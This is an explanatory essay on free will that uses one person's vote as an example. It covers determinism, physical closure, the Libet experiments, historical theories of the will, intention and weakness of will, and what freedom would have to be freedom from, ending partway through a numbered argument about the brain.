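# The will and its freedom: what free will could mean if the body and brain cause our actions

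## The question and the basic terms

Free will is the kind of control over our choices and actions that makes them up to us. Many philosophers add that it is the control a person needs to be morally responsible, and some define it that way. Greek and Roman philosophers argued about whether people could have free will if causes settle everything. Medieval writers worried more about a God who knows in advance what each person will do. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the debate returned to causes with the rise of modern science, and since the 1980s it has also had an experimental side, because neuroscientists began comparing the timing of brain activity with the moment people become aware of intending to move.

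Even a very small act raises most of the disputed questions about free will. At a meeting, the chair calls for votes in favour of a motion, and Mara raises her hand. Neurons fire in the parts of her brain that control movement, signals travel down her spinal cord and along the nerves of her arm, and muscles contract to lift her hand. When someone asks her about it afterwards, she says she decided to vote for the motion. Both accounts seem true. The difficulty is how they fit together, and whether Mara could have acted freely if the account about neurons is true.

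### Three claims about Mara's vote

People who doubt that Mara acted freely usually have one of three claims in mind, often without noticing which.

One claim, about physical causation, is that her movement, including the nerve activity that set it off, has a sufficient physical cause in her body and brain. A sufficient cause is a set of events that guarantees its effect. The claim about Mara rests on physical closure, the general thesis that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. Montero's *Varieties of Causal Closure* reaches this wording by repairing simpler versions. "Every physical event has a physical cause" is too strong, since the big bang may have had no cause at all. It is also too weak, since it allows that Mara's brain supplied only part of what moved her arm and a non-physical soul supplied the rest. Requiring a sufficient physical cause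 rules this out. But the decay of a radioactive atom seems to have no sufficient cause of any kind, so closure requires a sufficient physical cause only for events that have a sufficient cause.

A different claim is that the brain process that produced the movement began before Mara was aware of deciding, or happened without that awareness. This claim is about timing and the role of consciousness. The usual evidence for it comes from experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, in which a build-up of brain activity started before the moment when participants reported first wanting to move.

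Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If it is true, the state of the world a century before Mara's birth, together with the laws, already fixed that her hand would go up at that second. Indeterminism is the thesis that determinism is false, so that at some point the past and the laws allow more than one future. A single exception anywhere in the universe would make indeterminism true, even if it did not occur in anyone's brain.

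The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* warns against the common mistakes of confusing determinism with fatalism or predictability. Fatalism is the idea that certain things will happen no matter what we do. Determinism doesn't imply this, since Mara's vote may depend entirely on what she thought of the motion, and if she had disliked it, she would have kept her hand down. Determinism doesn't guarantee predictability either. A frictionless billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle obeys deterministic laws, but tiny differences in the first shot grow so fast that nobody could predict the ball's position for long. Conversely, Mara's friends might easily predict her vote in a world full of chance.

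Whether determinism is true is a question for physics, and physicists have not settled it. Quantum mechanics gives only a probability that a radium atom will decay in a given hour, and many physicists think the decay is truly random. But the theory's central equation is deterministic. Chance enters with an added assumption that measurement interrupts the process the equation describes, and several interpretations do without that assumption. One of them, which David Bohm worked out in 1952, is deterministic and makes the same predictions as standard non-relativistic quantum mechanics.

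### How the claims come apart

None of these claims about Mara entails another. Three versions of her vote show this. In each version, a different claim is true and the other two are false.

To start with physical causation, suppose that Mara's deciding is a process in her brain. She is aware of it from the moment it starts, and once under way it guarantees that her nerves fire and her hand rises. An hour earlier, a chance event in a few of her neurons tipped her towards the motion, but given the same past and the same laws of nature, it could have tipped her the other way. Her movement has a sufficient physical cause, even though her awareness was not late and the remote past did not fix her vote.

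How distant a cause is from an action affects whether it looks like a reason for that action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism, Ted heads for the fridge when a football game comes on. His thirst, the game and his memory of other Saturdays are nearby causes, and they look like his reasons for getting a beer. The state of the world in 1900 does not look like anyone's reason for acting.

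In this version of the case, activity builds up in Mara's motor areas half a second before she is aware of deciding. The activity makes it likely, but not certain, that she will raise her hand. In the last few milliseconds, whether the nerves fire is pure chance, and this time they do. Nothing, physical or otherwise, was sufficient to make them fire, and the past left open whether they would. Physical closure can still be true in this world, because it covers only events that have sufficient causes.

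Determinism without the other two is harder to imagine. Suppose Mara has a non-physical mind, that minds have always existed alongside matter, and that strict laws tie each state of a mind to earlier ones. Her conscious decision comes before the brain activity, and nothing physical would have been enough to produce that activity without the decision. The past, both mental and physical, still fixes her vote. Hardly anyone believes this, but it contains no contradiction. In *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, Lowe describes a less unusual position, that of a dualist (someone who holds that mental events are not physical) who thinks that minds arose out of matter and that causes determine every event. On that view, Mara's brain could cause a non-physical decision, which in turn causes the movement. The movement would then have a sufficient physical cause earlier, in her brain, so closure,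 at least in this form, does not rule out a non-physical mind.

If everything is physical and determinism is true, what Mara does is fixed a month ahead by the state of everything within a light-month of her, not by the state of her head alone. Starlight that was still outside the solar system a month ago can catch a woman's eye tonight and keep her outdoors. Only at the last moment, perhaps, is the cause of Mara's vote entirely inside her head.

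The independence is logical, and a logical difference can be too small to matter. Determinism would be false in a world where one particle appeared without cause every thousand years, somewhere in a region a thousand light-years in radius, and everything else followed strict laws. But this would not reassure anyone who feared for Mara's freedom. They worry about whether anything leading up to her vote was open, and a stray particle in deep space has no bearing on that.

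Predicting choices from brain activity does not establish determinism, though writers often move from one claim to the other. *Free will* (2011), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, starts from experiments in which brain activity predicted choices before people were aware of making them, and concludes that "physical and biological determinism rules". The post cites an accuracy of more than 80 per cent, which may leave nearly one choice in five wrongly predicted. Even perfect accuracy would show only that the brain had settled the choice some moments before the person was aware of it, and chance events the day before could still have influenced that choice.

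Nahmias observes in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will* that scientists tend to use "determinism" for what philosophers call mechanism, the view that the parts of the brain, their organisation and their interactions fully explain mental phenomena. He quotes Libet, who sets quantum uncertainty aside and asks whether the laws governing nerve cells fully determine our conscious acts. Mechanism is related to the claim about physical causation, and it could be true in an indeterministic world. Roskies and Nahmias argue that neuroscience cannot, even in principle, establish the sort of determinism that bothers incompatibilists, the philosophers who think determinism would rule out free will. This seems right at least for current recordings, which cover one brain for a short time and cannot show whether the world's earlier history fixed that brain's state.

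The wording also sways people with no training in philosophy. In studies summarised by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Nahmias and colleagues gave participants stories in which prior causes always fully determined the agents' decisions. A strong majority judged the agents free and responsible when those causes were the agents' own mental states, but fewer than 20 per cent did when the causes were neural events.

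Christian List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* on The Brains Blog, sorts the threats in much the same way. He separates the challenges from "radical materialism", from determinism, and from the claim that our intentions do not cause our actions. Each needs its own reply, since a good answer to one may not answer the others.

### Responsibility and the two marks of freedom

Suppose the motion was to dismiss a colleague for a theft that Mara knew he had not committed. Whether her vote was up to her matters to him and to anyone inclined to blame her. In this debate, moral responsibility most often means accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) defines a person as accountable for an action if she deserves blame for it when it is morally wrong, and praise when it goes beyond what others could reasonably expect of her.

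The answer then depends on what "deserves" means. One might blame Mara because blame will make her more careful next time or discourage others. Thomas Hobbes defended punishment partly on such grounds in the seventeenth century. The philosopher Derk Pereboom has made central a different notion, called basic desert. In this sense, people deserve praise or blame just for having acted as they did, with an understanding of the act's moral status, apart from any good that praising or blaming them would do. If Mara deserves blame in this sense, she deserves it even if blaming her changes nobody's behaviour. Her colleague might still do better to forgive her, since desert is a reason for blame that other reasons can outweigh.

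Some philosophers recognise a weaker kind of responsibility, which lets us judge that the vote showed Mara to be cowardly without first asking whether she could have voted differently. This makes the source of some disagreements about free will hard to identify. Two people may accept the same facts about Mara's brain and her past but disagree about whether she voted freely, because one requires the control needed for basic desert and the other requires less.

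Philosophers usually describe that control in terms of two conditions. The first, alternative possibilities, is that the agent could have chosen or done something else. Mara, for example, could have kept her hand in her lap. The second, sourcehood, is that the action comes from the agent in the right way, whether or not another action was possible. If a neighbour grabs Mara's wrist and lifts it into the air, she meets neither condition. Many philosophers think free will involves both, but Peter van Inwagen has identified it solely with the ability to do otherwise, and Linda Zagzebski solely with being the source.

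Determinism appears to threaten both marks. Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument holds that if our acts follow from the remote past and the laws of nature, neither of which is up to us, then our acts are not up to us either. The chain of causes behind the vote also runs back through Mara to a time before she existed, so she can seem to be just a step in the chain rather than the source of the vote. The claim that the brain comes first bears mostly on sourcehood, because if the movement was under way before Mara knew of it, one may wonder what she contributed. Physical causation alone less obviously threatens either mark, unless one already thinks of Mara as something more than her body and brain.

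### The main positions

Compatibilism is the view that we could have free will even if determinism is true. Compatibilists point out that coercion, brainwashing and irresistible urges take away a person's control, but they deny that ordinary causes do. Incompatibilism is the view that determinism would rule out free will. Incompatibilists can accept or reject determinism itself. Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine of that name, combines incompatibilism with the claim that we have free will, so libertarians must hold that determinism is false. Free will scepticism is the view that we lack free will, or at least the kind that basic desert requires.

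In *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing*, Björnsson and Pereboom (2014) distinguish two kinds of argument for scepticism about free will. The first, which draws on neuroscience and psychology, is that the relevant kind of willing does not cause our actions at all. The second, more common among philosophers, is that even if Mara's willing moved her arm, it did not give her enough control, whether or not earlier events determined her willing. Compatibilism is a view only about determinism, so a compatibilist who became convinced that conscious decisions never cause anything might become a sceptic without changing her mind about determinism.

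In late 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers around the world which of these views they accept or lean towards. PhilPapers' *Free will* gives the answers of 1,758 respondents. It also compares 2009 with 2020 for a narrower group of departments in Europe, North America and Australasia, most of which have doctoral programmes.

| Position | All respondents, 2020 | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 |
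|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.2% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Libertarianism | 18.8% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| No free will | 11.2% | 12.2% | 10.0% |

Most of the remaining respondents were undecided, combined several views, preferred some alternative or found the question too unclear to answer. Compatibilism has a clear majority, and its share rose slightly over the decade in the departments that allow a comparison. These figures may not represent philosophers as a whole, because only 23 per cent of the 7,685 invited completed the survey, and about four in five of those placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the style dominant in English-speaking universities. The question also offered a single option for "no free will", so the answers don't show how many of the sceptics had determinism in mind and how many were thinking of the brain.

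## What a will is

When people ask whether Mara voted of her own free will, they assume she has a will. Philosophers have used the word to mean a kind of desire, a power to choose, a mental act that sets the muscles going, or simply the action as the person experiences it. What would make the will free depends on which of these it is.

### Reasoned desire and self-movement

Aristotle had no word that quite matches "will", but Book III of his *Nicomachean Ethics* contains a theory of choice that later writers built on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* explains that he calls an act voluntary when it originates in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. Children and animals can act voluntarily in this sense, but choice also requires deliberation about how to reach an end. Suppose Mara wants a dry building and can vote on a motion to mend the roof. She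 may work out that her vote will help and so come to want to vote for the motion. In Aristotle's theory, this desire, shaped by her reasoning, is her choice.

In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas developed this into a theory of the will as rational desire. He held that the will by nature aims at what is good in general, and cannot move towards anything that does not seem good at the time. It is free in choosing the means to that good. Mending the roof looks good to Mara because it keeps out the rain and bad because it costs money, so her nature does not compel her to choose it. On this account, a free will chooses among imperfect goods by the agent's own reasoning.

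Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas thought Mara could have picked differently with exactly the same thoughts and feelings. He writes that a will can reject an option that attracts it because another option attracts it more, a new circumstance comes to mind, or a passing mood changes how the alternatives look. In all these cases her view of the options changes first, which fits the idea that her view determines her choice. But he also writes that the will can refuse to consider what attracts it, and scholars who read him as a libertarian rely on that remark.

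Some eight centuries earlier, Augustine had described the will as a power that determines itself. In his view, it is free because no outside power determines its choices. He did not clearly rule out that a person's own desires might determine them from within. He thought badly ordered desires can leave people unable to keep willing the good wholeheartedly. He reserved the term "true freedom" for a will in line with the good, which he believed people reach only with God's help. So even if nothing outside Mara forces her will, she could still lack the freedom Augustine valued most.

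John Duns Scotus, a generation after Aquinas, held that nothing other than the will is the total cause of its willing. On his view, at the instant Mara wills to raise her hand, she could still will something else, or at least not will to raise it. He accepted that nobody can will something in which they see no good at all, but he thought that even a soul in heaven, face to face with God, could refrain from willing what it sees as wholly good. For Scotus, a will is free if its choice stays open after all the reasoning is done. He based this on introspection, which is weak support because a person may be unaware of what moved her.

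### The last appetite and the power to act

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined the will as the last appetite or aversion in deliberation, the one right next to the action. While Mara deliberates, she feels drawn to the motion, then reluctant because of the cost, then hopeful, then afraid of what her colleagues will think. For Hobbes, deliberation is just this alternation, and it lasts until she acts or thinks the act impossible. The will is therefore an event, not a faculty, and animals have wills too, since they also waver between appetite and fear.

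Hobbes rejected the older definition of the will as a rational appetite because it would mean that nobody could act voluntarily against reason, and people plainly do. He also explained why only the last appetite makes an action voluntary. If Mara's earlier leanings towards the motion were enough to make her vote voluntary, then her earlier leanings against it would be enough to make it involuntary, and the same vote would be both. On this account, a person is free when nothing stops her from doing what she has a will to do, but an appetite is not the sort of thing that could be free.

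Locke agreed that freedom belongs to persons, but he took the will to be a power. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he starts from the power we all find in ourselves to begin or hold back, continue or stop, various movements and thoughts. He calls the mind's power to direct these the will, and an exercise of that power a volition. Volition differs from preference, since a man may prefer flying to walking without ever willing to fly. Freedom is a further power, to act or not act according to what one wills. A person can act voluntarily without it. Suppose someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door, and the man wakes to find company he has longed to see. He stays voluntarily because he is glad of the company, although he is not free to leave.

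Locke concludes that "Is the will free?" is a muddled question, like asking whether sleep is swift or virtue square, because the will and freedom are both powers, and one power can't have another. He has a separate argument for anyone who asks instead whether a person is free to will. A person is free in doing something if they can do it or not, as they will. So a person would be free in willing if they could will or not, as they will. That requires a second act of will to determine the first. If the second must be free in the same sense, it needs a third, and so on for ever.

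Locke's regress argument depends on defining freedom as doing what one wills. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid did not accept that definition for willing itself. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats an act of will as an effect and asks what caused it. If the person caused it, she acted freely, and if some other being did, the deed belongs to that being. This account does not require a second act of will. The regress therefore shows that freedom in willing cannot be the same as freedom in acting, but it leaves open whether there is another kind. Harry Frankfurt later used people's desires about their own desires to explain one sense in which a person can will what she wills.

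Locke thought people have more than the freedom to act. He held that "uneasiness", the discomfort of lacking something, determines the will, and that people usually act on the most pressing uneasiness. But they can also hold off from acting on a desire while they examine it, and he called this power "the source of all liberty". Mara can put off deciding until she has seen the accounts. A critic can ask what determines her to hold off. If it is another uneasiness, then suspending a desire is one more effect of the process it was supposed to interrupt. Holding off still makes a practical difference, since people who stop to think often choose better.

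### Willing as the action itself

Arthur Schopenhauer argued in *The World as Will and Representation* that an act of will and the movement of the body are one event, so neither comes first or causes the other. When Mara raises her hand to vote for a motion, she sees her arm as an object among others, as her colleagues do, but she also knows it from within, as will. If she resolved yesterday to vote that way, her resolution was a conclusion of her reason, not yet an act of will, and she could still revise it.

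*Necessity, responsibility and character* (Janaway, 2012) explains that, for Schopenhauer, an act of will is the same thing as a willed bodily action. Its causes are motives, meaning perceptions and thoughts that lead a person to act. Schopenhauer's essay on whether motives leave the will free won a prize from a Norwegian learned society, which had asked whether self-consciousness could prove that the human will is free. He replied that people who look within find that they can do what they will, such as turn left or right if they will to. They do not learn from this whether they could have willed otherwise, and asking whether they can will in accordance with their will starts a regress like Locke's. Writers often sum up his view by saying that one can do what one wills but cannot will what one wills.

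Schopenhauer redefined freedom as the absence of necessity to make the question clearer. On this definition, a will is free if no cause makes its acts necessary. He imagined a man who finishes work at six and tells himself that he could go to the theatre, climb the tower or run away for good, but is freely going home to his wife. Schopenhauer compares him to water that says it could make high waves or boil away, but is freely staying calm in the pond. Both could do the other things they list, but only if the right causes were present.

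The comparison assumes the disputed point, that motives necessitate actions as heat makes water boil. Schopenhauer based this on Kant's principle that every event in the world of experience has a cause that necessitates it. He added that he could find no exception among lifeless matter, plants, animals or people. Quantum mechanics has since made the principle less secure, but his objection to introspection does not depend on it. If someone feels nothing necessitating her will, it does not follow that nothing does. This applies to Scotus as much as to the man going home.

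### Ryle's case against volitions

Many philosophers have taken a volition to be a distinct mental event that comes before each voluntary movement and causes it. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), tried to show that there are no such events. Nobody reports having performed two difficult volitions before lunch, he observed, and even believers in volitions can't say how many it takes to recite "Little Miss Muffet" backwards. Nor can volitions be the choices and resolutions of ordinary life, since most voluntary acts follow no indecision, and people often resolve to get out of bed and then stay there. His best-known argument is a regress:

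1. A bodily movement is voluntary only if a volition caused it.
2. The same goes for mental acts, since people can also concentrate on algebra or compose a limerick voluntarily.
3. A volition is itself a mental act, so it is either voluntary or involuntary.
4. If it is involuntary, the movement it causes is not voluntary either.
5. If it is voluntary, an earlier volition caused it, and a still earlier one caused that, without end.

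So if people ever act voluntarily, something other than volitions must account for it.

Ryle considers the objection that premise 3 is false because "voluntary" and "involuntary" do not apply to volitions at all. He replies that "virtuous" and "wicked" would then not seem to apply to them either, which would embarrass moralists who base their systems on volitions. This would not be much of a problem for someone who uses volitions only to explain how movements start.

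Later defenders of volitions, among them Hugh McCann and Carl Ginet, make an exception to premise 2. They think willing is active by its own nature, as salt is salty by its own nature, and doesn't need an earlier act to make it active. This stops the regress but weakens the case for believing in volitions. If one act can be voluntary without a volition behind it, perhaps raising an arm can be too.

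Premise 4 is also doubtful. Hobbes holds that an act is voluntary because it comes from the agent's will, whether or not she willed to have that will. Mara never chose to want a dry building, yet nobody infers that she voted involuntarily. Ryle's example of a person who cannot help willing to pull a trigger suggests a compulsion that overrides everything else the person wants, but most unchosen wants are not like that. Reid would dispute premise 5 instead. He holds that a person causes her own volition and needs no earlier volition to do so. His difficulty is to explain how a person, as opposed to events in her, can cause anything.

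Ryle's regress argument refutes the simple theory that every voluntary act, mental or bodily, is voluntary because of an earlier volition. The argument works whether volitions are events in a soul or in a brain. His other objection, that the link between volition and muscle must remain a mystery, applies only if volitions are events in a soul.

Ryle replaced volitions with abilities and tendencies. A clown who trips on purpose makes much the same movements as a clumsy man, but the audience admires the clown's skill, which is a standing ability rather than a hidden event behind the fall. Ryle argues that tripping on purpose is one process, not an act of purposing followed by a trip. Schopenhauer had also refused to split a willed action in two, though for very different reasons.

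### What is left when the arm's rising is taken away

A skill lasts for years, so the clown's skill alone cannot explain why his fall tonight was deliberate when last night he really slipped. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked about the same difference in a simpler case. Suppose Mara raised her arm. What is left if we subtract the fact that her arm went up from the fact that she raised it? *Arm Raising and Arm Rising* (1980) restates the puzzle. Mara cannot have raised her arm unless it rose, but it could also have risen because a neighbour lifted it. Is there some further condition that, together with the rising, guarantees that she raised it?

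Willing might be trying. William James described a patient with no feeling in his arm. While the patient had his eyes closed, someone held the arm down and told him to raise it. When he opened his eyes, he was astonished to find that it had not moved. He had apparently done something, and it seems right to say that he had tried to raise it. The case also counts against Schopenhauer, since the patient willed the movement but his arm did not move. Wittgenstein objected that when he raises his arm he does not usually try to. A common reply is that people try in easy cases too, but mention it only when they expect difficulty. If Mara raised her arm easily, a bystander who had wrongly thought it was paralysed could truly say that she had tried and succeeded.

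Donald Davidson's answer, the most influential since the 1960s, is that what is left is a causal history. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), he argued that a person's reason for acting is a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, and that this reason causes the action. Mara wants a dry building and believes that her vote will help. She could have that reason and still raise her hand only to please the chair. According to Davidson, she voted for the sake of the roof only if that desire and belief caused her to.

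Davidson saw that such causes are not enough. In a later essay, *Freedom to Act*, he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief cause the movement they would justify, yet he does not let go intentionally. Hobbes's definition has the same problem, because the wish to be rid of the weight may well be the climber's last appetite before his hands open.

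Beliefs and desires must therefore cause the movement "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. One proposal is that an intention must come between the desire and the movement, since the climber never intended to let go. But he could form that intention and then, before he carries it out, horror at what he is about to do could loosen his hands. Many causal theorists now add that the intention must keep guiding the movement. If the rope snagged, a man letting go on purpose would adjust his fingers, unlike a man whose hands were only trembling. This requirement excludes the climber's case, but philosophers still have to explain what guidance is, and they have not reached general agreement on any version.

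### Intention

Most philosophers and scientists who study action now talk about intentions where earlier writers talked about the will. Nietzsche suspected that the single word "willing" covered something complicated, and the modern vocabulary separates its parts. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) sets out a conception that one of its authors, the philosopher Alfred Mele, has been developing since the 1990s. On this view, an intention is an attitude towards a plan, and its basic function is to get the plan carried out. The plan can be as simple as a representation of flexing one's wrist. Wanting to do something has the more modest function of helping to produce an intention to do it.

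Their example is Dr M, who wants to go to a party in San Diego and also to one in San Francisco. The parties are at the same time, and he lives midway between the two cities. While he only wants to go to each, he hasn't settled what he will do. When he decides on San Diego, he forms an intention, which settles the matter, and he starts making travel plans. Deciding is forming an intention, but people can have intentions without having decided anything, because often, as Ryle noted about voluntary acts, there was no uncertainty to resolve. Urges, like wants, don't settle what a person will do. Someone may feel an urge to scratch and firmly intend not to.

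Since deciding is an act, Ryle could ask whether Mara's decision was voluntary, and whether she first had to intend to make it. She may well have intended to make up her mind about the roof, but she did not first have to intend to decide in favour, so a regress of intentions need not start.

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains why intentions are not just strong wants. Dr M can rationally want to be at both parties, but he cannot rationally intend to be at both when he knows that he can't. People who intend to do something also have to work out further questions, such as how to get there, and they tend not to reconsider, so they don't have to start deliberating again every hour. This lets them plan and coordinate with other people.

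Bratman used the demand for consistency to argue that people can try to do something without intending to do it. He imagined playing two video games at once, one with each hand, where each game has a target to hit. The games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, and he knows this. It is still reasonable for him to try for both, because that improves his chances of hitting one. If trying to hit a target required intending to hit it, he would be irrational, because he would have two intentions that he knows he cannot both fulfil. Bratman adds that people who try to do something must still intend something, here perhaps to hit one target or the other.

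Intentions also differ in timing. A proximal intention is an intention to act now, such as Mara's intention to raise her hand as the chair calls for votes. A distal intention is an intention to act later, such as an intention to call a friend tomorrow. Schopenhauer would not have counted distal intentions as willing. Yet much of people's control over their lives seems to depend on them, because people form them when they have time to think.

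If we speak of intentions instead of a will, the question of freedom becomes whether people have the right sort of control over which intentions they form and whether they carry them out.

### Weakness, the anarchic hand and habit

Locke describes a drunkard who sees that he is losing his health and his money. Between bouts he resolves to stop, but at the usual hour he goes back to the tavern. If the will moves only towards what seems good at the time, as Aquinas thought, the tavern must look good to the drunkard at that hour, perhaps because thirst clouds his judgement. Locke once thought that the greater good determines the will, but he gave up the idea because people like the drunkard can see the greater good clearly and still not pursue it. In his later view, the drunkard goes back because he is uneasy without his companions and his drink, while the loss of his health, though he acknowledges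 it, does not make him uneasy enough to stay away.

Hobbes can easily allow for acts against reason, but he has trouble explaining what makes any of them weak-willed. On his account, the drunkard's will is simply his last appetite, which is for drink, and his morning resolution was a mere inclination. For Ryle, weakness of will is having too little of the tendency to stick to one's tasks, and it can appear even in someone who never made a resolution. The concept of intention better explains the drunkard's broken promises to himself. In the morning he formed a distal intention not to drink that evening, meant to withstand his thirst, and in the evening he gave it up. Richard Holton has argued that weakness of will consists in giving up resolutions too readily, and that acting against one's better judgement is a separate failing. On this view, a man who thinks he should stop drinking but never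 resolves to would be acting against his better judgement without being weak-willed.

Anarchic hand is a condition in which one hand makes complex, apparently purposeful movements against its owner's wishes. It can follow damage to the frontal lobes or to the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. The affected hand may undo buttons that the other hand has just done up. The neurologist Sergio Della Sala described a woman whose left hand, to her dismay, took fish bones from the leftovers at dinner and put them in her mouth. She knew that the hand was hers, but she could not stop it.

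Locke's account treats this like his own example of a man whose arm strikes a friend in a convulsion. The movement goes on whatever the woman prefers, so she is not free with respect to it. The case is harder for Schopenhauer's account. He holds that every bodily movement is will made visible, and he distinguishes voluntary movements as responses to motives, which include things the person perceives. The hand went for food that she could see, so his account seems to count the movement as voluntary. Davidson's theory gives the right result for the fish bones, since she presumably had no desire to eat them. But if she did want the ice cream, her desire and the sight of it might have caused the grab, and the movement would still not have been her action, because she did not intend to take it. She intended to leave it alone, and that intention had no control over the hand.

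A driver who signals before a turn seems to present the opposite problem, because she is in control but may not have thought about signalling. Triggiani and colleagues ask readers whether they intended to signal the last time they turned left, and whether they were conscious of that intention. People make many movements automatically, with no conscious intention, and still count them as voluntary. This is a problem for Hobbes's claim that voluntary motions always depend on a preceding thought of where to go and how, and a bigger problem for the view that a conscious volition comes before each voluntary act. Theorists of intention can say that the driver had a proximal intention without being conscious of it, or that her distal intention to drive home by a certain road triggered a practised skill. Researchers who define intentions as conscious states, such as the psychologist Daniel Wegner,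 would have to say that she signalled without a proximal intention to do so.

Ryle's test for whether someone acted on purpose does not depend on what went through their head. To find out whether a yachtsman went out to sea on purpose or drifted out on the tide, he asks whether bad news from home or a coastguard warning would have stopped him. The driver passes a similar test if she would have left the indicator alone on seeing that the road to the left was closed. The woman with the anarchic hand had good reason not to eat the fish bones, but that did not change what the hand did.

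## What a free will would have to be free from

The woman with the anarchic hand was not free to leave the fish bones alone because her own hand got in the way, as a locked door does when a prisoner wants to leave his cell. MacCallum (1967) argued in *Negative and Positive Freedom* that all talk about people's freedom has the same form, in which someone is free *from* something *to* do or become something. If a speaker leaves out one of these parts, the listener has to fill it in from the context. Even "free beer" fits, since it means that people are free *from* the usual demand for payment *to* drink the beer. "Smith is free to leave the country" may mean only that no law stops him, though he may still lack the fare.

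"Mara has free will" leaves open what she is free to do, which part of her is free, and what might stop her. The action could be raising her hand or deciding to raise it, and Locke tried to keep these two freedoms apart. The person could be the whole living Mara, her mind, or only the part of her that reasons. MacCallum suspected that being unclear about which self is supposed to be free is a major source of confusion about free will. Philosophers have given the most varied answers about what might stop her.

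MacCallum was writing about politics and arguing against Isaiah Berlin's division of liberty into negative and positive kinds. Berlin replied, in a passage quoted by The Open University, that some cases of freedom don't fit the three-part form. A man struggling against his chains, for example, may want only to get them off. But the chains make him unfree only because they prevent some movements, whether or not he has planned any, so his case still seems to fit the form. The form also implies that nobody is free without qualification, because everyone is free from some things and not from others.

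### Obstacles, threats and cravings

Hobbes thought that freedom meant freedom from external obstacles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition of liberty as the absence of impediments that are not part of the agent's own nature. Water is free to run down its channel but not to cross it, because the banks are in the way. It cannot run uphill either, but Hobbes says that it lacks the power to do so, not the liberty. He says the same of a lame man who cannot walk, whereas a man in bonds lacks liberty because the obstacle is outside him.

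On this definition, Mara is not free to vote if someone has strapped her wrist to her chair, but if a stroke has paralysed her arm, she is free to vote but unable to. It also implies that her brain could never make her unfree, because it is inside her. This dismisses the worry about brains too easily. The strap and the stroke leave her with equally little control over her vote, so it can hardly matter so much whether the obstacle is inside or outside her body.

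Threats are different, because they work through the person's own decision. Suppose the chair has told Mara that she will lose her job unless she votes for the motion. Hobbes would still call her free. He thought that a man who throws his cargo into the sea to save his ship does so willingly, since he could have refused. Morse (2011), in *Neuroscience and the Future of Personhood and Responsibility*, distinguishes literal compulsion, such as a spasm, which is not an action, from metaphorical compulsion, where a person acts intentionally but faces a terrible choice. His example is someone who must kill an innocent person or be shot. He thinks killing would be wrong, but a court may excuse it because most people would find the threat extremely hard to resist. Mara still chooses, but the threat has left her no acceptable alternative. How far this excuses her depends on what she stood to lose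 and how her vote affected others.

A person can be compelled from within, without anyone else forcing them. Suppose Mara so dreads being in a minority that she raises her hand whenever the majority does, whatever she thinks of the motion. Plato described people whose reason does not govern their passions as slaves to them. MacCallum shows how this fits his account of freedom: once people identify themselves with their reason, a surge of passion becomes an obstacle to what they "really" want. It is hard to tell a compulsion from a strong desire. Morse asks why an addict should lack control when other people with strong desires keep it, and an addict's own report that he could not help himself does not prove that he lacked it. Ryle's test for acting on purpose may help. If Mara would have kept her hand down on learning that the treasurer had forged the accounts, her dread did not completely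 control her.

One agent can control another without any obstacle, threat or craving. If a neuroscientist altered Mara's brain so that she decided in favour of the motion and felt content about it, most people would think she had lost something. But it is hard to say how the neuroscientist's influence differs from that of an ordinary upbringing, and incompatibilists have based arguments on this difficulty.

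### The past, the laws and chance

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume distinguished the liberty of spontaneity from the liberty of indifference. A person has liberty of spontaneity when she does what she wills and nobody forces her. Liberty of indifference is the absence of necessity and causes. Hume thought that spontaneity is what people ordinarily mean by liberty and the only kind they need to preserve, but that they constantly confuse it with indifference. He thought this was partly because people seldom feel any necessity when they act, although a spectator who knows their motives and character can usually predict what they will do.

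Suppose Mara votes to mend the roof. If nobody has threatened or forced her, she has spontaneity, whether or not determinism is true. She has indifference only if nothing, including her own motives, made her vote necessary.

Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether a free will would have to be free from the past and the laws of nature. MacCallum remarked that people find it notoriously difficult to see causes as constraints on the will. An ordinary obstacle resists what someone tries to do, as a locked door does when Mara pushes it. Mara never struggles to lower her hand and finds that the past is keeping it raised. The Stoic Chrysippus, who believed that causes determine every choice, held that an action is up to you when it results from your own view of the options rather than from compelling circumstances. An incompatibilist can accept all this about resistance and still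 object that, if the past allowed Mara to want only one thing, she would have had only one future open to her, even though she would never run into an obstacle.

Epicurus taught that atoms sometimes swerve slightly from their paths. Many readers think he meant to make room for free will, although scholars dispute this and nobody knows how he thought it would work. Suppose an atom swerves in Mara's brain and her hand goes up, although everything she believes and wants is against the motion. The past no longer determines what she does, but she has less control than before. Hume argued that an action gives no ground for praising or blaming a person if it does not come from anything lasting in her character. So Mara would also want to be free from chance, at least when it interferes between her reasons and her hand. This makes complete indifference an odd thing to want. Libertarians usually ask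 for less, a choice that the past leaves open and that she would make for reasons whichever way she chose. Whether luck undermines even that kind of choice is a separate question.

### One's own brain

People who say "my brain made me do it" seem to want freedom from something much closer than the remote past. There is a simple argument that the wish makes sense only if a person is something other than her brain:

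1. Something can hinder or control a person only if the person is distinct from it.
2. If everything is physical, Mara's perceiving, wanting, weighing and deciding are activities of her brain and body.
3. In that case there is no Mara apart from her brain and body for them to hinder or control.
4. So she could be free from them only if she were something else, such as a soul.

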